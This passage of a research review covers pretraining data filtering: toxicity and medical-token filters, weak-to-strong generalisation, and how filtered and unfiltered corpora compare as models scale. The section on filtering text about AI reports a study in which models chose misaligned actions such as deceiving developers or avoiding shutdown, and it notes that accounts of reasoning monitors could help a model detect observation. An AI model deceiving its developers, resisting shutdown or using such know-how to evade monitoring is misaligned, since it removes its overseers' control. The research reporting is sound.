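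The result may not carry over to a typical corpus. C4 is unusually clean, so the study compared a model trained on very little abuse with one trained on a good deal. Most web corpora probably fall somewhere in between. The models were also small, and those with 4chan text trained on more text overall. When the models were strongly steered, prompts designed to produce harmful answers succeeded 46 percent of the time on the clean model and 38.5 percent on the one trained with 4chan text. With 200 prompts, that gap could be chance.

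Rathi and Radford got a different result for medicine when they trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. On new questions of both types, the model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. A model may be able to refuse a medical question without understanding medicine, by detecting that the question contains words it was never trained on.

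If this explanation is right and filtered models merely separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, they should struggle to tell unfamiliar subjects apart. In tests, the token-filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered ones, but they were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted a model to discuss one of these subjects and refuse the other would have less control after filtering. Toxicity is hard to detect for a similar reason, since abusive posts mostly use ordinary words that the model has read elsewhere.

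The good result for refusals also depended on filtering tokens rather than whole documents. The model trained with document filtering, the method most published pipelines use, refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions. This is possibly because the documents that passed the filter still contained scattered medical phrases, so medical words weren't clearly unfamiliar to the model.

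O'Brien and colleagues propose a distinction between knowledge and propensities that fits most of these results. Knowledge such as a laboratory method is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so removing them can leave a lasting gap in what a model knows. A propensity, such as a tendency to insult people or comply with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge, and a model can learn it from almost anywhere in its training data. Filtering should therefore work well against knowledge and less well against propensities. They offer this as a hypothesis, and the experiments behind it differ in their models, data and tests as well as in the material removed.

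### Filtering what models read about AI

Text about AI systems is a useful test of that distinction because it may affect how a model behaves as well as what it knows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models trained on stories and articles about misbehaving AI become more likely to misbehave. They used a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000. The blocklist flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, which they replaced with more of the remaining text.

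The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters and gave them 4,174 scenarios that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from texts about AI safety. Each scenario offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The researchers trained two further models on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems facing similar choices behaved either well or badly. They wrote no such documents for the scenarios based on textbooks, so those scenarios test whether the effect generalises.

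| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios from articles | Misaligned choices, scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices, so a filter can change a model's propensities. Ignorance alone doesn't explain the drop, because a model guessing at random would choose the misaligned option half the time. But adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and Tice and colleagues report that doing both was about as good as adding examples alone. They point out that many of the added documents describe an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, while the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about such decisions.

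After further training for helpfulness and safety, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model with good examples still chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time on the scenarios from articles, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. The model with bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one. This resembles the 4chan result, in which exposure to unwanted behaviour made later correction easier.

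With the filter, the average score over seven general benchmarks fell from 49 to 48 percent. The largest drop, from 33 to 28 percent, was on a test of how well models handle the letters in words. The team trained only one model of each kind, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The scenarios are a larger limitation because the models only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The models were too weak for the team to test them on long tasks.

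Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering when the danger comes from what a model knows. For example, detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning might help it tell when it is being observed. Filtering might remove that information, which examples of good AI behaviour wouldn't do.

Quality filters could also unintentionally change which documents about AI end up in the training data. Because FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours science over entertainment, it may have removed a lot of science fiction about hostile machines while keeping technical articles about AI risks. None of the experiments described here measured how such a shift affects a model's behaviour. A developer could test this by counting documents about AI before and after each filter, then running scenarios like these on models trained with and without the filter.

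## Can a fixed classifier keep up with a stronger model?

FineWeb-Edu's classifier has 110 million parameters whether the model that trains on its selections is small or very large. The argument that such a filter will become inadequate has three steps:

1. Cost keeps the selector small.
2. The models that train on its selections keep getting stronger.
3. A stronger model can learn from more kinds of text, so more and more of what it could use is text that the selector can't recognise as useful.

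At a threshold of 4, the FineWeb-Edu prompt rules out the graduate topology text from the earlier example. A model that can barely do arithmetic loses almost nothing when the filter removes this text, but the filter also removes it for a model that can follow proofs and could learn a good deal from it.

### How large a selector can a developer afford?

Training costs about three times as much as scoring, per parameter and token. If a developer scores P tokens, trains a model of M parameters on N tokens and spends a share s of the training compute on scoring, the largest affordable classifier has

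m = 3sMN / P

parameters. For a training run of 10²⁶ operations and a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, a 1 percent budget pays for a classifier of about 2 billion parameters, nearly 20 times the size of FineWeb-Edu's. Cost therefore limits the selector's size relative to the model in training, but it doesn't fix the absolute size. The relative limit is strict, though. Unless the developer trains on more tokens than the crawl contains, a 1 percent budget can't pay for a classifier with more than 3 percent of the model's parameters.

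A selector can also improve without getting larger. Rathi and Radford trained a pair of language models with 61 million parameters each on FineWeb-Edu and used them to detect medical tokens. The pair had an F1 score of 0.880, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters. When the training text also included medical papers, enlarging the models from 61 million to 224 million parameters raised the score only from 0.877 to 0.894.

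The teacher labels may be harder to improve. Rathi and Radford used labellers far more capable than the models they trained, and they say that such a gap becomes harder to find as the trained models grow. A developer that is training its strongest model so far has no stronger model of its own to write the labels.

The models are almost certainly improving. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, which has fallen over time, as OpenAI's has. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower loss means a better model. The third step of the argument, about what a stronger model can use, is the hardest to test.

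### How a strong student can outdo a weak teacher

A weak supervisor doesn't always hold a strong model back. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned small language models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and fine-tuned much larger models on those imperfect labels. They compared each large model, the student, with its small teacher and with an identical large model that had trained on correct labels. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

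(student − teacher) / (model trained on correct labels − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 75 percent and the model trained on correct labels 90 percent, the student has recovered half of the gap.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but over 40% for some closely matched pairs |
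| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

On the language tasks, rewarding the student during training for confidence in its own answers raised the median from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent for the smallest teacher and largest student.

A student model can outperform the teacher model that labeled its training data because the student has already learned a lot in pretraining. The labels only have to indicate which task to perform, and the student can apply what it learned to examples that the teacher got wrong. Larger students reproduced fewer of their teachers' mistakes.

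How much a student improves on its teacher depends heavily on the type of mistakes in the teacher's labels. In a simplified test, Burns and colleagues gave students labels with random errors, and the students became much more accurate than the labels. When the students could reproduce the errors exactly, they barely improved on their teacher. In another test, Burns and colleagues wrote the teacher's answer into each question, which made it easy to copy, and the share of the performance gap that the student recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

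Quality classifiers tend to make errors that are easy to copy because the errors depend on a text's style, length and subject. When Burns and colleagues mislabeled the longest examples, student models began to copy the errors much sooner than when a weak model made the errors.

Later theory supports this distinction. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) separates a teacher's variance, the error that changes with the training sample, from its bias, which persists. In the simple networks it studies, a student can always improve on a teacher whose errors are mostly variance, but it can reduce bias only under further conditions. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, prove that a student's error can shrink as the square of its teacher's, so cutting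 the teacher's error tenfold can cut the student's a hundredfold. They also identify conditions under which the student doesn't improve on its teacher.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that, with plenty of data, a student trained on a weak teacher's labels corrects wrong labels early in training but may get worse again if training continues. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and finds that the teacher's quality limits the student.

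Better methods exist, but they may not work on large models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents search for such methods using a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. On a test of chat preferences, two of the researchers had recovered at most 0.23 of the gap by hand, while the agents recovered 0.97. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the result improved by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

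### Why a stronger model can't correct an exclusion

In these experiments, the student could use its own knowledge of an example to override a bad label. A model can't correct a filter's mistake this way, because it never trains on the pages the filter removed. If two crawls differ only in the pages that the filter rejects, they produce the same corpus, and the same training procedure then produces the same model, however large it is. The model's behaviour therefore can't depend on what the rejected pages contained.

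One method that Wen and colleagues describe discarded half of the examples and recovered 75 percent of the gap. But it used the strong model's internal representation of every example to choose which half to keep, and a small classifier that filters a crawl doesn't have access to these representations.

Burns and colleagues also ran two experiments that come closer to filtering. In one, they trained students on only the 5 to 20 percent of examples the teacher was most confident about. This helped when the teacher's labels were about 60 percent accurate, but the benefit disappeared at 70 to 80 percent, because the student could then learn from the less certain examples too.

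In the other, they fine-tuned models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on average, including on puzzles somewhat harder than those they trained on. On puzzles rated above 2000, which are hard for people, they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. The result isn't universal, since large models trained on easy examples often did well on language tasks. All these models had already been pretrained on a broad corpus, so a filter on the pretraining data could do more damage.

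A student can still learn about missing examples if similar ones remain. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) calls this coverage expansion and distinguishes it from correcting bad labels. In the paper's example, a rule labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and leaves all other reviews unlabelled. A classifier that only counts words may learn nothing beyond those two words, but one that uses a language model's representation of each review also does reasonably well on the unlabelled reviews.

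The condition they use is called expansion. Let A be the correctly labelled examples, B the unlabelled ones, and N(U) the neighbours of a group U, such as paraphrases of its members. Expansion requires that, for every group U that makes up more than a share q of B,

P(N(U) | A) > c × P(U | B).

Every sizeable group of unlabelled examples must have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Then, if a student that gives similar answers to similar examples is wrong about many unlabelled examples, it will also be wrong about many labelled ones.

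The theory concerns labels, but the same idea applies to pages the filter wrongly removes. If the filter removes nearly every page on a subject, the remaining pages have few neighbours in the corpus, and a stronger model has little to generalise from.

### Can a larger classifier learn from a smaller one?

A developer can use weak-to-strong generalisation one stage earlier, when training the classifier, because the classifier trains on labelled examples. Rathi and Radford tested this with medical text. They trained weak classifiers on top of a 13-million-parameter language model, using up to half of their labelled data. The weak classifiers labelled the other half, and the researchers used those labels to train a classifier on top of a 224-million-parameter model.

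The larger classifier labeled individual tokens more accurately than the smaller one that had taught it, but it was consistently less accurate than its teacher at classifying whole documents. This is discouraging for most existing pipelines, which filter whole documents.

The difference may come from the number of labels. By the paper's figures, the larger classifier had about 4 million labelled tokens but only about 64,000 labelled documents. With more labels, errors are more likely to average out. This explanation fits another of the paper's experiments, in which every token was given the label of its whole document. Those labels are often wrong for individual tokens, but the resulting token classifier was only slightly worse than one trained on precise labels. The researchers didn't vary the number of labels separately, so the explanation is untested.

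### When unfiltered images overtook filtered ones

The first clear evidence that a fixed filter can become a handicap came from research on images. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini et al., 2024) trained models to match pictures with captions, using a pool of 128 million pairs from the web. A common filter used an existing model to select the 10 percent of pairs whose captions best fitted their pictures.

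After training on 128 million samples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data was on average 7.5 percentage points more accurate across 18 tasks than the model trained on unfiltered data. Beyond about 450 million samples, the model trained on unfiltered data did better. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, compared with three or four times for the other model.

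Goyal and colleagues explain the reversal by the declining value of repetition. If b is the value of a sample on first use, its value after k repeats is

b × (1/2)^(k/τ),

where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. They estimated an initial value of 0.18 for the best tenth of the data and 0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. The best data therefore falls to the other group's starting value after about 0.85τ repeats. In their experiments, a fresh batch of worse data was more useful than the best data after about four passes.

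They concluded that the best threshold depends on the training compute, and later experiments on text with different thresholds also suggested this. They also warned that with a pool ten times larger, it might take many more passes before the unfiltered data gave better results. Their result shows that good data can run out, but it doesn't show that the filter misjudged which data was good.

### When unfiltered text overtakes filtered text

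Mohri and colleagues tested the most extreme version of this idea for language models, using no filter. They drew random pools of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM-Pool, a 240-trillion-token collection of Common Crawl text, and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters. For each dataset, they looked for the lowest loss that any combination of model size and training length could reach, regardless of how much compute it took.

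The comparison on the smallest pool included the unfiltered text and the output of five filters. Three were the English, repetition and stop-word filters, each used alone. The other two were RefinedWeb, which is the full set of heuristic rules, and DCLM-Baseline, which is the complete pipeline.

With the 15-million-parameter model, four of the five filters beat the unfiltered text, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. With models of 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text beat all five filters after enough training, and this happened sooner with larger models. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a one-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text.

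The researchers measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written educational texts. This result is more surprising because the first two are filtered corpora, so models trained on unfiltered text became better at predicting filtered text than models trained on the filters' output. Results on three simple question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

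Larger pools needed much more training before the unfiltered text won. The table compares it with RefinedWeb for the one-billion-parameter model.

| Size of the unfiltered pool | Passes needed to beat RefinedWeb | Tokens trained on, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | about 1 | about 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion tokens | about 3 | about 6 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | about 10 | about 100 billion |

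A pool 15 times larger needed about 150 times as much training. An 80-million-parameter model beat RefinedWeb on the smallest pool, but the team projected that it would never do so on the largest. For a given pool, a larger model needed fewer passes.

Repetition explains part of this, as it did with images. DCLM-Baseline kept only about 14 million tokens of the smallest pool, so training a large model soon means repeating the same text. The team reran the comparison with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, more than RefinedWeb had kept, and the unfiltered pool still gave better results with a large enough model. So the extreme shortage of text doesn't explain the whole effect.

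The results support the claim that stronger models can use more of what a filter rejects, but they don't show that the rejected text was too advanced for the filter to recognise as useful. Much of it was in other languages, repetitive or oddly formatted, and a larger model may be better at learning from ordinary text of that kind. To test whether filters reject useful text because it is too advanced for them, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on difficult pages that a filter rejects but expert readers value.

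The experiments also can't show that using no filter is the best choice, only that it can beat these five filters. A filter that removed only worthless text would do at least as well as no filter, if that text had no accidental benefit.

### How much junk can a large model tolerate?

To find out why unfiltered text did so well, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the smallest pool. The first was strings of "words" drawn at random from 10,000 invented ones, each three to eight letters long. The second was new web documents with their words shuffled.

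Every amount of shuffled text made the 15-million-parameter model worse. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the shuffled documents than without them, except when they outnumbered the original text eight to one. Even then, its loss was still falling when training stopped. Random strings did little harm to large models, and a small amount seemed to help slightly.

A shuffled document still contains some information. If "France" and "Paris" often appear in the same document, a model can learn that they are related even without a readable sentence. The benefit disappeared in a test of only the first token of each document. At that point, a model has no context to show whether the document is shuffled, so it can't set aside what it learned from the shuffled ones.

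The team's mathematical explanation uses the simplest kind of network, which multiplies its input by a matrix of rank r. The rank is the number of separate patterns the network can store. The training data comes from several tasks with non-overlapping inputs, and each task has one pattern to learn. The lowest error the network can reach is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise,

where σ₁², σ₂² and so on measure the patterns' importance in the training data, in descending order. The network learns the r most important patterns and misses the rest. Suppose three useful patterns have importances of 5, 3 and 1, and two junk patterns have importances of 4 and 2. For simplicity, assume that filtering doesn't change these numbers.

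| Rank of the network | Useful patterns learned from filtered data | Useful patterns learned from unfiltered data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 and 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5, 3 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| 5 | 5, 3 and 1 | 5, 3 and 1 |

Junk displaces useful patterns in a small network, but a large network has room for both, so filtering gives it no advantage. Since junk never helps under this explanation, it shows only why large networks tolerate unfiltered text. Their better results with unfiltered text must come from something else, such as useful text that the filters discarded.

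### How far away is the crossing point?

Mohri and colleagues used their results to estimate how much compute it would take for training on all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool to beat training on the RefinedWeb selection. They assumed 600 training tokens per parameter in one estimate and four passes over the pool in the other. Both estimates came to about 10³⁰ operations.

The estimates match on compute but imply very different models. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ operations would train a model of about 17 trillion parameters on 10 quadrillion tokens, which is about 42 passes over the pool. With the same compute and four passes, the model would have about 170 trillion parameters.

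| Training run | Operations | Projected crossing as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models | 10²⁶ | 10,000 |
| Largest current pretraining, as estimated by Mohri and colleagues' source | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2,000 |
| Forecast for 2030 that they cite | 10²⁹ | 10 |

In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes the first figure from Kaplan's article and adds that it includes post-training. A reply to that post points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. If the projection is right, no developer is close to the point at which it should stop filtering, whichever of these figures is used.

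The projection could easily be wrong. The one-billion-parameter model's crossing on the largest pool took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, and the estimate is about a billion times larger. Both fitted lines match the data closely, but a good fit over a short range is weak evidence about such a distant point. The experiments used only one type of network and a fixed training method, and larger crawls contain a greater share of duplicates. More efficient training methods could bring the crossing closer, or they could help models trained on filtered text just as much.

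Developers may need to loosen the strictest filters much sooner. At full scale, DCLM-Baseline contains about 3.8 trillion tokens. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens at the traditional ratio of 20 per parameter, or about 100 trillion at 600 per parameter. That would take about 5 or 26 passes over DCLM-Baseline, but earlier work that Mohri and colleagues cite found diminishing returns after about four. RefinedWeb's rules, which keep 13 percent of the text, would leave about 31 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool. That would cover the 18 trillion tokens without repetition and the 100 trillion with about three passes. Books, code and machine-written text could also relieve the shortage.

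### False text that looks good

A large model can tolerate junk if it can distinguish it from useful text. A false statement in a well-written article is harder to tell apart from useful text. Mohri and colleagues point out that a model that trains on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" will learn the wrong capital.

They derive a condition for when a filter helps with such errors. Suppose a share π of the training text relevant to a question supports the right answer. The filter keeps a share a of that text and a share b of the text supporting wrong answers. In their model, filtering improves the loss on the question by

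−log(π + (1 − π) × b/a).

The filter helps only if the share of false text it keeps (b) is smaller than the share of correct text it keeps (a). A filter that keeps 80 percent of the correct text and 20 percent of the false text lowers the loss by 0.47 when half of the text is correct, but by only 0.04 when 95 percent is. A very strict filter can do harm if it removes nearly all the correct text on a rare subject. For example, when 95 percent of the text is correct, a filter that keeps 1 percent of the correct text and 2 percent of the false text raises the loss by about 0.05.

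To estimate π, the team searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions and had GPT-5 mini classify them. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. In astronomy, the figures were 2.03 and 0.14. Most documents did neither. This suggests outright errors are fairly rare in these subjects, but the team chose subjects with distinctive vocabulary. False claims may be more common on medical treatments or politics, where more people have a reason to spread them.

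DCLM-Pool also contains only text from before 2023, when the web had much less machine-written text. Pages that are fluent but false may be more common in newer crawls, and a filter that favors polished style offers little protection against them.

### Why safety filters are different

A safety filter is supposed to make a model worse at some subjects, so a lower loss is the wrong goal for it. Large models can learn from shuffled documents, so they may also learn from the fragments of dangerous text that a filter misses.

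The most direct evidence comes from Rathi and Radford, who kept their medical filter fixed while increasing the trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Within this range, the compute slowdown from filtering grew with model size for both token and document filtering, so the fixed classifier became more effective as the models got stronger.

However, a filtered model can keep improving even as its slowdown relative to an unfiltered model grows. Suppose the loss on medical text falls in proportion to C^(−α), where C is the training compute, and α is half as large for filtered models as for unfiltered ones. With 100 times more compute, the slowdown grows tenfold, but the filtered model also matches an unfiltered model trained with ten times more compute than the one it matched before. Safety depends on whether the model can carry out a dangerous task, and a growing slowdown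 doesn't prevent it from eventually reaching that level.

The test also didn't include a large size gap between the classifier and the models trained on the data it selected. The classifier had 224 million parameters, more than the smallest trained model and an eighth as many as the largest. A one-trillion-parameter model would be about 4,500 times larger than the classifier. At that scale, the few samples the classifier misses might be enough to reverse the trend, as Rathi and Radford warn.

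### Working out what the filter withheld

A model may also learn a withheld fact without reading any page that states it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and several known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although none of the fine-tuning documents named it. This kind of inference was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

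Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some text improves a model's ability in a subject without containing knowledge of that subject. A classifier trained to recognise medical text would let such text through even if it made no mistakes.

A model can infer some wrongly removed facts, but only if the corpus still contains the necessary premises. Suppose a fact follows from three others, and the model has learned each of them with an independent probability g. The chance that it has learned all three is g³, which is 73 percent when g is 0.9 and 12.5 percent when g is 0.5. These are upper limits on the chance of inferring the fact, because the model must also combine the premises correctly. A filter that removes most pages on a subject also removes many of the premises, so inference helps least where accidental losses are most concentrated. A model also can't infer arbitrary facts, such as the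 name of a village's first schoolteacher, from general knowledge.

Safety filters face the opposite problem. Developers try to remove a narrow set of dangerous pages and keep the surrounding science, so the premises are likely to remain, and a stronger model may be able to reconstruct some of the missing knowledge from them. The near-chance scores of the filtered biology models suggest that models of 6.9 billion parameters could reconstruct little of it, but they are weaker evidence about much stronger models. A developer could remove the premises as well, but that would discard many more harmless pages and much of the model's ability in ordinary biology.

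## Ways to use a weak score without discarding text

With a threshold of 3, a filter removes a page that scores 2.9 and keeps one that scores 3.1, although a 110-million-parameter classifier can't measure quality that finely. Developers can get more from the same score by comparing a page only with similar pages, combining several scores, or using it to set how often the model trains on a page. For dangerous subjects, they can also use the score to decide which parts of the model a page may change.

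### Comparing pages within a topic

Part of the error in a classifier's score may depend on the page's topic:

score = value + topic bias + other error.

If a classifier underrates every page about games by one point, a single threshold for all topics removes many good ones. Ranking those pages only against each other cancels the bias, because it is the same for all of them. Ranking within a topic doesn't cancel a bias that differs between pages on that topic, so a classifier that underrates chatty writing still places forum posts about car repair below encyclopaedic articles about it.

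For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues divided each of their 24 topics into 20 quality tiers. They set each topic's share of the corpus by training many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures and predicting the best mixture from the results. Within a topic, a curve gives the number of times the model trains on text at quality percentile x, where x runs from 0 to 1:

f(x) = C (x − 0.4)ᵖ e^(λ(x − 0.4)) for x of at least 0.4, and 0 below that.

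The team chose C, p and λ so that the area under the curve gave the right amount of text and no tier was repeated more than seven times on average. They compared this with plain cut-offs by training one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The table shows each model's bits per byte on correct answers, where lower is better.

| Selection | General questions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
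| Top 50% | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30% | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10% | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Top 5% | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Olmo 3's curve | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

The size of the gain depends on the set-up. In a second experiment with models of the same size, quality-based repetition without the topic mix scored 1.022, 0.821 and 0.809, still better than every plain cut-off, but by less. Adding the topic mix improved the scores to 0.993, 0.758 and 0.783.

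The method still discards the bottom 40 percent of every topic, which assumes that all topics have the same share of worthless text. It also inherits the topic classifier's mistakes. The team sorted pages by topic but not by format, so the method ranks forum posts against articles on the same subject.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that separates subjects even earlier. Small classifiers pick out pages on mathematics, code and science before any simple rules run, and each group then gets its own rules. The team found that the usual rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in each group of technical web text in its final corpus, or about 1.8 trillion in total. The team's own classifiers and judge models had selected this text, so the figure measures how much two selection methods disagree. The disagreement is still large, and it falls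 almost entirely on technical subjects.

The same team varied how many of 20 quality tiers to keep. The top three worked best for the smallest models tested and the top six for the largest, which supports the argument that stronger models can use more of what a strict filter rejects. The final model has 501 billion parameters, with about 23 billion active for each token. Its training run was much larger than any in the test, so the team kept nine tiers, or 45 percent of the text, and repeated the best tiers about twice. That schedule was roughly 10 percent more compute-efficient than sampling the nine tiers evenly. The team chose nine by extrapolation and didn't train a second full-size model to check that choice.

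### Combining classifiers with different preferences

In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) scored Common Crawl with three classifiers, DCLM's and two that each imitated a different large model's educational scores. They used each classifier to sort the pages into 20 equal groups, numbered from 0 to 19, and gave every page the highest of its three numbers. A page that one classifier scores too low can therefore still be included if another scores it higher.

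The published totals suggest that the three classifiers agreed little about which pages were best. Group 19 would contain 5 percent of the pages if all three had chosen the same top twentieth, and 14.3 percent if they had chosen independently. It contained 12.6 percent of the tokens, though a share of tokens isn't quite the same measure as a share of pages. The classifiers agreed somewhat more about bad pages. Groups 0 to 6 contained 9.2 percent of the tokens, compared with 4.3 percent if the choices had been independent and 35 percent if they had been identical.

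Taking the highest score removes fewer good pages but admits more bad ones, since any one classifier can admit a bad page by overrating it. *propella-1* (2026) examined 10,000 documents from each of the corpus's five quality levels. Even the top level included heavy marketing and pages with little information. Combining scores also can't correct a bias that all the classifiers share, and two of these three have the same base model and were trained on labels produced with similar instructions.

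Su and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on one trillion tokens each. The model trained on their best text scored 59.0 percent on MMLU, while the one trained on DCLM's corpus scored 53.4. Nearly half of their best text was machine-written, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining classifiers. The model trained on their full corpus scored 53.0, about the same as the DCLM model. But their full corpus had four times as much unique human-written text as DCLM's, which matters more in a long training run.

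Better labels can also improve a single classifier that uses little compute. The Reflection Team tested several classifiers on hand-picked pages, including well-written ones on taboo subjects. The team measured how often each classifier ranked a good page above a bad one, which guessing would do 50 percent of the time. FineWeb-Edu's classifier did so 52 percent of the time and DCLM's fastText classifier 65 percent. A fastText classifier trained on the team's own labels reached 75 percent, and a stronger in-house classifier 91 percent. The test pages were few and chosen to expose particular failures, so these percentages don't apply to the web as a whole. In training experiments, ranking text with the in-house classifier instead of DCLM's made models 1.35 times as compute-efficient.

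### Judging lines or clusters instead of pages

A line-level filter deletes the bad lines and keeps the rest of the page, which helps long documents most. In the earlier example, where one word in 10,000 is on a blocklist, a page-level filter removes 63 percent of 10,000-word pages. If lines average 20 words, a filter that deletes only the affected lines would remove about 0.2 percent of the text in those pages. The gain that Gowtham and colleagues reported after switching from pages to lines is consistent with this, though they changed several rules at once.

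A classifier that scores single lines has less context than one that scores whole pages, which creates new errors. It can misclassify a table row or a proof step as debris. It can also score tidy prose higher, as a page-level classifier can, and would then remove informal remarks from a page it otherwise keeps. Token-level filtering applies the same idea to individual tokens and has similar problems.

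Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFiltering*, went the other way and judged whole clusters of similar text. Their method has four steps:

1. Split long documents into chunks of up to 2,048 tokens and compute an embedding of each.
2. Join similar chunks into clusters, and similar clusters into larger ones, to form a tree with six levels.
3. Starting at the top, have a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score up to 100 random chunks from a cluster.
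4. Keep the whole cluster if its average is high, discard it if the average is low, and otherwise repeat the process on its subclusters.

The strong model scored fewer than 10 percent of the chunks, but that is still a large number. FineWeb has about 6 billion chunks, so scoring a tenth of them would take 600 million calls to the model. By comparison, the label set for FineWeb-Edu's classifier has about 460,000 documents.

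With N scores per cluster and K clusters in the final division, the paper proves that, with probability 1 − δ, the average quality of the discarded text is at most

α + √(ln(1.3K/δ) / N),

where α is the threshold for discarding and quality runs from 0 to 1. For 1,000 clusters, 100 scores each and δ of 5 percent, the square root is 0.32. With the educational prompt, the team discarded clusters below 0.1 and kept those above 0.2, so the guarantee is too loose to separate the two. In practice, the team used a less conservative estimate of the error.

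The evidence therefore comes mainly from training. Models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on 172 billion tokens of filtered text, did 1 to 5 percent better in relative terms than models trained on unfiltered text. The method beat FineWeb-Edu's classifier for the two smaller models and matched it for the largest. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call that comparison inconclusive because the two filters used scores from different large models.

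This approach avoids the errors of a small model imitating a large one, but it keeps the large model's biases and adds errors from the clustering. If the machinist's page on telescope mirrors falls into a cluster of hobby diaries with a low average score, it is discarded with them, even if Gemini would have given it a 4. Because similar pages are discarded together, the training data can lose every page that states a particular fact.

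### Letting the score set the odds

A softer method is nearly as old as large language models. It is the random threshold that Gao copied from GPT-3, whose developers described it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Their classifier gave each page a score s between 0 and 1, and they kept the page if a random number from a Pareto distribution was larger than 1 − s. With their setting of 9, the chance of keeping a page is

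k(s) = (2 − s)⁻⁹.

A page that scores 1 always enters the training data. The chance of inclusion is 42 percent at a score of 0.9, 2.6 percent at 0.5 and 0.2 percent at 0. The stated aim was to include some documents unlike the classifier's positive examples.

Random selection takes no extra work and, unlike a fixed threshold, lets a developer use the surviving pages to estimate what the unfiltered crawl contained. The developer records k, the probability of keeping each page, and gives every survivor a weight of 1/k, so a survivor with a score of 0 represents 512 pages like it. These estimates can reveal that the filter removed most pages on a subject even if the developer kept no rejects for an audit, although they would be very noisy for small groups.

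Sampling pages at random according to their scores does less for the trained model. If 50 pages state a fact and all score 0, there is a 91 percent chance that none is kept. The sampling still has the classifier's bias, though it applies it less strictly. A gentler sampling curve would keep more of these pages, but the model would then spend more of its training on junk.

A developer can also keep every page and add a control token to the start of each one before training, for example one token for high scores and another for low scores. The model learns to predict text given the token, and the developer supplies the high-score token when people use the model. The model can still learn facts from low-scoring pages, while the high-score token discourages it from writing in their style.

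Mohri and colleagues' tests with shuffled documents give some reason to expect tagging to work, because a tag would supply the context that large models lacked at the first token. But if a good page gets the wrong tag, the model may recall its facts less readily when given the high-score tag. Comparing tagged and filtered training at several model sizes would show how serious this problem is. Tagging also saves no computation, because the model trains on everything. It is a poor safeguard against dangerous knowledge, since anyone who controls the input to an open model can change the tag.

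### Rewriting low-scoring pages

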